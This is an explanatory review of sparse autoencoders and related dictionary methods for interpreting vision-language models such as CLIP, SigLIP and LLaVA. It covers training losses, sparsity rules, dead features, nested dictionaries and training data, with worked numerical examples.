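# Sparse dictionary methods for interpreting large vision-language models

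## Vision-language models and the idea of a sparse dictionary

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes both images and text. Some match images with captions, which makes them useful for search and for labelling photographs. Others take an image and a question and write an answer. Both kinds learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images and captions from the web, and nobody programs in what they learn. For each image, caption or word, the model computes a vector, which is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, and updates it at each stage of processing. This vector is called a representation. Nobody can read it directly, because the individual numbers have no agreed meaning.

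Sparse dictionary methods are meant to make representations readable. They learn a large set of directions, called the dictionary, and rewrite each representation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can recognise, such as parrots or rain. A feature is a direction together with the rule for when and how strongly it is active. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary by rebuilding representations from a few active features.

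One reason to look inside a vision-language model is to find out what it relies on. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, stuck a note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and OpenAI's model CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. The wrong label alone does not show whether CLIP missed the apple or registered both apple and note and ranked the note higher. Telling those apart requires looking inside the model. The same goes for biases. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes understanding where such systems have blind spots, and how biases in the data surface in their behaviour, as a form of responsibility. Another reason is to control what a model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that changing one feature in an image encoder can insert a concept into the text a model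 writes about a picture, or suppress it, without retraining.

### Matching images with captions

CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. At first they trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which caption as a whole belongs to which image. SigLIP, from Google, has the same two-part design but a different training loss.

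A training step starts from a batch of $N$ pairs. Each encoder computes its vectors, a learned linear map brings images and captions to the same number of dimensions, and the program scales every vector to length one. Call the image vectors $u_i$ and the caption vectors $v_j$. Their dot product is then the cosine similarity, and the model computes it for all $N \times N$ combinations as $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, u_i \cdot v_j$, where $t$ is a learned scale. The loss is

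$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The left-hand term is small when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions among the $N$, and the right-hand term is small when each caption is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared over a billion image-caption combinations, of which 32,768 were correct.

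The result is a space that images and text share. To classify a photograph, a user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one closest to the photograph in that space. In this way CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 image classifier on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. However, the loss only rewards a matching pair for being more similar than mismatched ones, so images and captions can still occupy separate regions of the space. In practice they do, and this separation is known as the modality gap.

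### Patches, layers and the residual stream

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and turn the pixels of each patch into a vector called a patch token. A picture 336 pixels on each side, cut into 14-pixel patches, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. The encoder adds one more token, the class token, which starts as a learned vector with no pixels and gathers information from the others. The original vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), used the class token's final state to represent the whole image. CLIP's text encoder similarly splits a caption into tokens and uses the vector at the end-of-text marker to represent the caption.

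The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the large version of CLIP's image encoder. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes for language models.

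An image has many representations, one for each token after each layer. A dictionary trained on class tokens after layer 22 may not fit patch tokens, or class tokens after layer 11.

### Feeding an image to a language model

A multimodal language model connects an image encoder of this kind to a language model. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connection is a single matrix $W$. It maps $Z_v$, the vectors that CLIP computes for the patches, to $H_v = W Z_v$, which has the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the later LLaVA-1.5 projects 576 image tokens from 1,024 numbers each to 5,120 numbers each. The language model receives these image tokens alongside the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

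Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen in both. They first trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the language model also frozen. Then they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. Because the encoder never changed, LLaVA's image vectors are exactly CLIP's, and a dictionary learned on CLIP can be used in LLaVA unchanged.

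Newer models are less convenient. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors still enter the language model's context like any other token, but the developers kept training the encoder along with the rest of the model (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also compresses the image, using a small network to merge each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). It also takes vectors from several depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, a scheme known as DeepStack (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three versions of this scheme. The original adds extra crops at higher resolution, whereas Qwen3-VL adds vectors for the same grid of patches from other encoder depths. Either way, a dictionary trained only on the tokens at the language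 model's input misses part of what the model receives about the picture.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some individual neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers. The activation of a neuron that responds to both does not by itself show which one is in the picture.

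The standard explanation combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its vector space, and a representation that extends further in that direction expresses the concept more strongly. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) supports this hypothesis by noting that simple linear classifiers can recover many properties, such as object category, from a network's vectors, and that most operations on these vectors are linear. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

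A space of 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for many thousands that are nearly perpendicular, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$ in size. If 20 concepts are present, all at strength 1, projecting the representation onto one concept's direction gives 1 plus interference of about 0.14 from the other 19. With 500 concepts present, the interference would be about 0.7, and the reading would be close to useless. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together. This is at least plausible for images, since a photograph of a kitchen, for example, is unlikely to also show giraffes or tanks.

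Neither hypothesis is established, and polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise. In the first, two concepts have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the concepts' directions do not overlap and a rotation would separate them. In the second, the network does not store concepts as directions, and in the third, it composes representations without distinct features.

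### The dictionary problem

Put $n$ representations, each with $d$ numbers, into the rows of a matrix $A$. The task, in the notation of Papadimitriou and colleagues, is to find a dictionary $D$ with $c$ directions as its rows, and a matrix of activations $Z$, that solve

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{with few non-zero entries in each row of } Z.$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of $A$ and $ZD$. Each row of $A$ is a representation $a_i \approx \sum_k z_{ik} d_k$, where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $z_{ik}$ is how strongly that feature is active. Papadimitriou and colleagues limit each direction to a length of at most one, which keeps the activations of different features on a comparable scale.

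The number of features $c$ is the dictionary's width, and $c/d$ is its expansion factor. $c$ is usually larger than $d$, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. In the CLIP experiments of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, $d$ is 1,024 for a class token inside the encoder, and the expansion factor ranges from 1 to 64. The widest dictionary has 65,536 features, of which about 20 are active for each image.

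Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does this job. Sparsity, written L0, is the number of non-zero entries in a row of $Z$, averaged over the data; a lower L0 means a sparser code. Explained variance is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A - \bar{A}\rVert_F^2},$$

where every row of $\bar{A}$ is the average representation. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and an $R^2$ of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

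Lowering L0 tends to lower $R^2$. With no limit on L0, any $d$ independent directions, including the original axes, can rebuild every representation perfectly, so a perfect $R^2$ alone does not show that a dictionary is useful. With L0 at 1, each representation can use only a single direction, and the method becomes a kind of clustering that puts a photograph of a dog on a beach under "dog" or "beach" but not both. Useful dictionaries lie between these extremes. Researchers compare methods by plotting $R^2$ against L0. When Papadimitriou and colleagues did so for four vision-language models, on 600,000 representations, SAEs rebuilt the data better than an older factorisation method at equal sparsity. Good results on this plot do not show that the features are meaningful. Nothing in the equation refers to concepts, so separate tests are needed to establish whether a direction corresponds to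 one.

### From natural images to CLIP, and a new dispute

The equation long predates its use on neural networks. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to small patches of natural photographs. The directions it found looked like short edges at various positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Researchers studying artificial networks looked at individual neurons instead. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found neurons that responded to a subject in several forms, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Polysemantic neurons were harder to interpret, and according to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), they led researchers to learned dictionaries. Two groups published such dictionaries for language models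 in 2023, and one of the groups split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

Hugo Fry applied the method to CLIP in 2024, training an SAE on the image encoder's class tokens for ImageNet photographs. The SAE explained 86 per cent of the variance with about 26 active features per image. Fry also examined the encoder's own MLP neurons and judged them much harder to interpret than the SAE's features, as each neuron typically mixed three or four unrelated things. Sukrut Rao and colleagues independently trained an SAE on CLIP at about the same time.

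Since then, the case against neurons has weakened, at least for other kinds of model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, a co-author of the CLIP neuron study, is a broader challenge. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first described them. Architectural improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret, without changing its size or training data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what language-model neurons add to the output, and found two unrelated concepts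 at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

Researchers disagree about how sparse the neuron activations in language models already are. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations in one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss tolerance to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had one clear function, that would be a lot of neurons to interpret for a single token.

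These results come from an image classifier and from language models reading text, so they do not overturn Fry's judgement of CLIP's neurons. That judgement, however, was one person's reading of top-activating images, and Cammarata blames weak tools for part of the old impression of disorder. The results also concern the hidden units of MLPs, whereas most of the vectors that researchers want to read in a vision-language model are in the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many neurons and attention steps, or in the shared space at the end of a dual encoder. A vector there has coordinates but no neurons of its own, and some method still has to split it into parts. The dictionary equation can do that whether or not superposition correctly explains how the parts were mixed.

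## How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The dictionary equation has two unknowns, the directions $D$ and the activations $Z$. Even when the directions are known, finding the best activations for one representation is a hard search, because there are many ways to choose 20 features out of 65,536. A sparse autoencoder avoids this search by using a small network, the encoder, to compute the activations in a single pass. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions together.

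### One training step

The vision-language model stays frozen throughout. Researchers run it on their data, store the representations, and train the SAE on those. Let $a$ be one stored representation. The encoder has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $e_k$ for each feature, and it computes a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot (a - b) + e_k,$$

where $b$ is a learned offset. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero, and those that survive are the activations $z_k$. The decoder adds up the active directions and puts the offset back, giving the reconstruction $\hat a = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$. The loss has the general form

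$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises activations that are not sparse, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ keeps features from falling out of use. Many variants omit either $S$ or $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, and some SAEs for dual encoders add a penalty that aligns images with text. Training uses no labels. At each step, an optimiser averages the gradient of the loss over a batch and adjusts every weight, bias and direction slightly to reduce the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* trained its CLIP dictionaries for 100,000 steps with batches of 4,096 representations.

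The encoder's weights $w_k$ and the dictionary's directions $d_k$ are separate parameters, but they often start out equal. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) initialise the encoder as a copy of the dictionary, so each score begins as the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction.

### An example with three directions

Suppose the representation is $(4, 3)$ and the dictionary has three directions of length one: a horizontal one $(1, 0)$, a vertical one $(0, 1)$ and a slanted one $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the representation, with no offset or biases, the horizontal direction scores 4, the vertical 3 and the slanted $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$.

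If the sparsity rule keeps one feature, it keeps the slanted one. The reconstruction is $4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84)$, which leaves a squared error of $1.12^2 + 0.84^2 = 1.96$. If the rule keeps two, it adds the horizontal direction with its score of 4, and the reconstruction overshoots to $(6.88, 3.84)$, raising the squared error to 9. The error rises because the slanted direction already points partly along the horizontal axis, and the horizontal score counts that part a second time.

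Training can correct some of this double counting. If the encoder's weights were $(1, -0.75)$ for the horizontal feature and $(0, 1.25)$ for the slanted one, the activations would be 1.75 and 3.75, which rebuild $(4, 3)$ exactly. But those weights are right only when the slanted feature appears together with the horizontal one. If it appears with the vertical one, its weights should be about $(1.67, 0)$. A single pass through fixed weights cannot give the right activations in both cases, so training produces a compromise between the combinations that occur in the data.

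### Rules for keeping features

The simplest SAEs use a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and add the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations:

$$z_k = \max(0, s_k), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k.$$

Researchers want to limit L0, the number of active features. L0 changes in whole steps and so gives no gradient, so they use the L1 penalty instead. This substitute is imperfect because it depends on the size of activations as well as their number. For example, the vector $(4, 3)$ can be written as $4(1, 0) + 3(0, 1)$ or as $1.75(1, 0) + 3.75(0.6, 0.8)$. Both use two features, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5.5\lambda$ for the second.

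The penalty also makes activations too small. If only the slanted feature is active, the loss is lowest at $z = 4.8 - \lambda/2$, although 4.8 gives the best reconstruction. Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage in language-model SAEs by freezing the set of active features and re-optimising their values. The values tended to rise in ReLU SAEs but not in SAEs trained without the penalty.

Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, because halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that trainers usually prevent this by holding each direction at length one, and that an alternative is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

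**TopK** SAEs do without the penalty. They keep the $k$ largest scores, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(s), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2.$$

This removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher choose L0 directly. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed language-model representations better than ReLU SAEs, and the gap grew with the width of the dictionary. The drawback is that a photograph of a blank wall gets as many features as one of a crowded street. The dictionary also becomes tuned to the $k$ used in training. When Gao and colleagues let a trained SAE use slightly more features, its reconstructions improved a little, but with many more they became much worse.

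**BatchTopK** relaxes the fixed number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, pool the scores of all $B$ representations in a batch and keep the $Bk$ largest:

$$z_k^{(i)} = \begin{cases} s_k^{(i)} & \text{if it is among the } Bk \text{ largest scores in the batch,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average is still $k$ active features, but each representation can use more or fewer. In an SAE for the language model GPT-2 Small, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, was among the tokens with very few.

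If this rule were kept after training, the features of one image would depend on which other images were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, which they set by taking the smallest activation kept in each batch and averaging it over many batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives this as the standard procedure. With a fixed threshold, the number of active features (L0) can drift from its target. CLIP dictionaries trained for 20 active features had between 19 and 25 in use, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*.

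**JumpReLU** SAEs have a threshold from the start and learn a separate one, $\theta_k$, for each feature:

$$z_k = \begin{cases} s_k & \text{if } s_k > \theta_k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. Suppose a feature scores 4.8 on images that contain its concept and up to 2 on images that do not. A ReLU can silence the false alarms only with a bias of $-2$, which also cuts the true activation to 2.8. A threshold of 2 silences them and leaves 4.8 as it is.

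The difficulty is in learning the threshold. For almost any single representation, moving $\theta_k$ slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over the whole dataset does change smoothly:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_k} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_k\, d_k \cdot (a - \hat a) \,\big|\, s_k = \theta_k\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_k(\theta_k).$$

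Here $p_k(\theta_k)$ measures how often scores fall right at the threshold. Raising the threshold switches off the feature in those borderline cases. The expectation is the resulting increase in reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ is the reduction in the penalty. Training therefore raises the threshold when $\lambda$ is larger than the expectation and lowers it when $\lambda$ is smaller. The program estimates the expression from scores in a narrow window around $\theta_k$.

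Researchers cannot set the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE directly, so they have to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to reach a given sparsity. These newer rules differ only slightly in quality, and the difference depends on the model. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on the language model Gemma 2 9B, and BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the vectors better than JumpReLU at every sparsity that Bussmann and colleagues tried, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest setting.

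### Dead features

A feature that the sparsity rule sets to zero has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. A feature that is set to zero on every representation stops learning, stays at zero and is called dead. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90 per cent of the features in their SAEs died. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive.

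An early remedy was resampling, which periodically gives dead features new starting values. Gao and colleagues instead initialised the encoder as a copy of the dictionary and added an auxiliary loss. The highest-scoring dead features, usually 512 of them, produce a reconstruction $\hat e$ of the error left by the live features, $e = a - \hat a$. The auxiliary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$, is added to the total loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This gives dead features a gradient again and moves their directions towards what the dictionary is missing, until some score high enough to become active in the main reconstruction. With both measures, only 7 per cent of the features in a 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

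The auxiliary loss remains in use, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to dictionaries that span several layers of a language model. However, the loss does not always work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial data and finds that dead features are still common at an L0 of 15, in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in the nested SAEs described next. Most of these features do activate, but very rarely, which suggests that training has converged to a poor solution.

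### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity can distort features that belong to a hierarchy. Suppose one feature stands for dogs and another for poodles. Every poodle is a dog, so both should be active on a picture of a poodle. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the dog direction into the poodle feature and leaving the dog feature off. The dog feature then stands for "dogs other than poodles", so the label "dog" is misleading. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) demonstrates this problem, called feature absorption, on artificial data with a known hierarchy. In an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, the general features turned off whenever their more specific ones were active.

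Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, counter this by putting the features in a fixed order and requiring the early part of the dictionary to work alone. For a set $M$ of lengths, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert a - b - \sum_{k \le m} z_k d_k \Big\rVert^2.$$

With 65,536 features and the settings in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the first 4,096 features must rebuild each representation on their own, as must the first 12,288, the first 28,672, and the full set. If the poodle feature comes late in the order, the early features must still rebuild the representation of a poodle without it, so the dog feature has to stay active. The nesting changes only the loss, so it works with any of the sparsity rules above.

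The same paper tested whether the order of the groups matches a real hierarchy, using photographs of species and nested groups sized to match the levels of the biological classification. For each feature, it measured how closely related the species were in the 16 images that activated the feature most strongly. Features in the last and largest group were the most specific, with an average depth of 4.1 in the classification. The first group averaged 3.3 and the second 2.9, so the order matched the hierarchy only roughly, although the first group had just three features.

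Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka for a different kind of nesting. Their loss does not single out the early part of the dictionary. All features are available at every level, and what grows is the number that may be active:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \lVert a - \hat a_i \rVert^2, \qquad \hat a_i \text{ rebuilt from the } k_i \text{ largest scores}, \quad k_i = 2^i.$$

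The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or larger for small $k_i$ to favour sparser solutions. This version addresses the rigidity of TopK more than it does absorption. It extends an idea of Gao and colleagues, who summed the losses for two values of $k$ so that a dictionary would work at more than one sparsity.

### Matching pursuit

None of these rules removes the double counting in the example, because they all compute every score from the original representation. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, chooses one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. For $(4, 3)$, the slanted direction again has the highest score, 4.8, and subtracting its contribution leaves a remainder of $(1.12, -0.84)$. The program then scores all directions against this remainder, which gives 0 for the slanted direction, $-0.84$ for the vertical and 1.12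 for the horizontal. Adding $1.12 \times (1, 0)$ to the slanted direction's contribution gives $(4, 3.84)$, with a squared error of 0.71, compared with 9 for the one-pass encoder.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE around this procedure. The encoder starts with the remainder $r = a - b$ and repeats

$$j = \arg\max_k\, d_k \cdot r, \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j$$

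for a set number of steps, and training adjusts the directions to make the final remainder small. After each step the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, and its squared length falls by the square of the chosen score. In the example it goes from 25 to 1.96 to 0.71. More steps can therefore never make the reconstruction worse, and a user can stop at a chosen error instead of a chosen number of features. The price is speed, because a representation with 20 active features needs about 20 rounds of scoring in place of one.

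The matching-pursuit SAE had a higher $R^2$ than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity on representations from CLIP, SigLIP and two image-only encoders. Its dictionary contained more strongly overlapping directions than theirs, but the directions it selected for any one input overlapped less. In a test with 20 artificial concepts, 11 general and 9 specific ones below them, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but distorted the relations among concepts on the same level. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the relations within them, as long as concepts on the same level did not overlap too much.

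However, matching pursuit is greedy, so an early choice can be a poor one. The horizontal and vertical directions together rebuild $(4, 3)$ exactly, but the method misses this pair because the slanted direction scores highest at the start. *From Flat to Hierarchical* lists greediness among the method's limitations and presents the method as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a better SAE for every purpose.

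### What sparsity costs on vision-language models

Most comparisons between sparsity rules come from language models. The broadest comparison for vision-language models is by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who tested SAEs with four rules (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) against Semi-NMF, an older factorisation method. The SAEs beat Semi-NMF, which also uses non-negative activations but has no encoder and alternates between solving for activations and directions. The test used 600,000 embeddings (final output vectors) of the COCO dataset of captioned photographs, taken from CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting image and text content in sequence.

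BatchTopK performed slightly better than the other SAEs, but the lead was too small to be a strong reason for choosing it by itself. Papadimitriou and colleagues used it in their later experiments partly because TopK and BatchTopK trained more stably and needed less tuning.

The choice of L0 matters much more than the choice of rule. For Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final image vectors, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports an $R^2$ of 31.3 per cent with one active feature, 60.6 with 10, 66.8 with 20 and 74.9 with 50. The first feature recovers almost a third of the variation, the next nine add about 3 points each on average, and the last thirty add about a quarter of a point each. Even with 50 features, the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variation, and these figures don't show whether the missing part affects the model's behaviour.

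Widening the dictionary also improves reconstruction. The paper labels these dictionaries as 16 times wider than the representation, but the 66.8 per cent matches its result for a dictionary with no expansion. At 16 times the width, the paper reports 77.6 per cent with 20 active features. If the label is a mistake, widening the dictionary from 768 to 12,288 features improves reconstruction slightly more than going from 20 to 50 active features does. Compared with plain BatchTopK, the Matryoshka loss lowers $R^2$ by 3.3 points in the narrowest dictionary and 0.9 points in the widest.

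Zaigrajew and colleagues report figures that look far better. At "80% sparsity", meaning that 80 per cent of features are zero, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors and their reconstructions is 0.99, and less than 10 per cent of the variance is unexplained. But their smallest dictionary for the large version of CLIP has 6,144 features, so about 1,230 are still active at that sparsity. The table converts the sparsity percentages in their ImageNet results for this dictionary size into numbers of active features.

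| SAE | Active features per image | Variance explained | Dead features in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, strong penalty | about 490 | 81.5% | 0 |
| TopK, trained with $k = 64$ | about 310 | 82.8% | 335 |
| TopK, trained with $k = 256$ | about 610 | 98.9% | 296 |
| BatchTopK, trained with $k = 64$ | about 760 | 83.8% | 1,477 |
| BatchTopK, trained with $k = 256$ | about 730 | 99.0% | 919 |
| Matryoshka, weighted towards sparsity | about 1,050 | 99.3% | 4 |
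| Matryoshka, equal weights | about 1,550 | 99.8% | 22 |

CLIP's vectors here have only 768 dimensions, so a Matryoshka SAE that uses about 1,050 features per image is not sparse enough to make the representation easy to read. The table also puts the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at a disadvantage, because Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the limit on active features after training. The TopK SAE trained with 64 active features therefore ran with about 310, a kind of mismatch that Gao and colleagues had found to be harmful.

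When Zaigrajew and colleagues instead kept only the strongest activations, a TopK SAE trained with $k = 32$ did slightly better than their Matryoshka SAE at the sparsest settings, but fell behind as the number of active features grew. The clearest advantages of their method are that one dictionary works across a wide range of sparsity and almost no features die. This last result does not contradict *SynthSAEBench*, which studied the other kind of Matryoshka SAE at a far lower L0.

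Good scores on both measures do not guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary, which could rebuild every vector with a single active feature because it would have directions everywhere in the space.

### A dictionary fixed to words

SpLiCE, introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), does not learn a dictionary. It takes a vocabulary of concepts, runs each word through CLIP's text encoder, and uses the resulting vectors $t_k$ as the directions. For each image it then solves

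$$\min_{c}\ \Big\lVert a - \sum_k c_k t_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out. The penalty is the same L1 norm as in the earliest SAEs, but there is no encoder, and the program carries out a new optimisation for every image. (Some methods lie in between, and learn the directions but still solve for the activations afresh each time.)

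SpLiCE's advantage over an SAE is that each coefficient already corresponds to a word, whereas someone has to work out what each SAE feature responds to. However, SpLiCE can describe an image only with the words in its vocabulary. If none of them captures a visual pattern that CLIP represents, SpLiCE has to approximate the pattern with the words it has or leave it in the error. It also needs images and text to share a space, so it does not apply directly to the intermediate layers of an image encoder. Even in a shared space, the modality gap is an obstacle. To reduce its effect, Zaigrajew and colleagues follow SpLiCE in first subtracting the average image vector from images and the average text vector from text.

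## The images and captions used for training, and how many are needed

An SAE's training data limits which concepts it can learn, much as a fixed vocabulary limits SpLiCE. If a concept never occurs in the training images, nothing in training leads the SAE to learn a direction for it. Researchers choose these images separately from those used to train the vision-language model, and they usually choose far fewer.

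### Billions of images for the model, a few million for the dictionary

Dual encoders learn from pictures and captions collected from web pages. OpenAI did not release the 400 million pairs it used for CLIP, so other groups assembled open collections. The non-profit LAION published LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs, and then LAION-5B, whose English part, LAION-2B, has about 2 billion. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that another collection, MetaCLIP, has around 2.2 billion.

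A few dictionaries are trained on the same kind of data as the models they interpret. In *CLIP-Scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released eight SAEs, one for each of eight layers of a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. They trained each SAE on 4.5 million LAION-2B images, or about 1.2 billion tokens at 257 per image (256 patches and the class token). In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for six dual encoders on a random sample of 1 million LAION embeddings.

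Most other dictionaries for image encoders are trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses ImageNet for CLIP, the image-only encoder DINOv2 and a ResNet classifier. *From What to How* (2025) uses it for CLIP models that were themselves trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp and the 5-billion-pair DFN-5B.

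Dictionaries for multimodal language models need to be trained on images paired with text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images, and balanced the numbers of image and text tokens.

| Dictionary | Images | Representations per image | Passes | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Scope | 4.5 million, LAION-2B | 257 | about 1 | CLIP (LAION version) |
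| Dhimoïla and colleagues | up to 1 million, LAION | final vector | not stated | six dual encoders |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical* | 1.3 million, ImageNet | about 261 | 50 | DINOv2 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | 1.28 million, ImageNet | class token | about 320 | CLIP |
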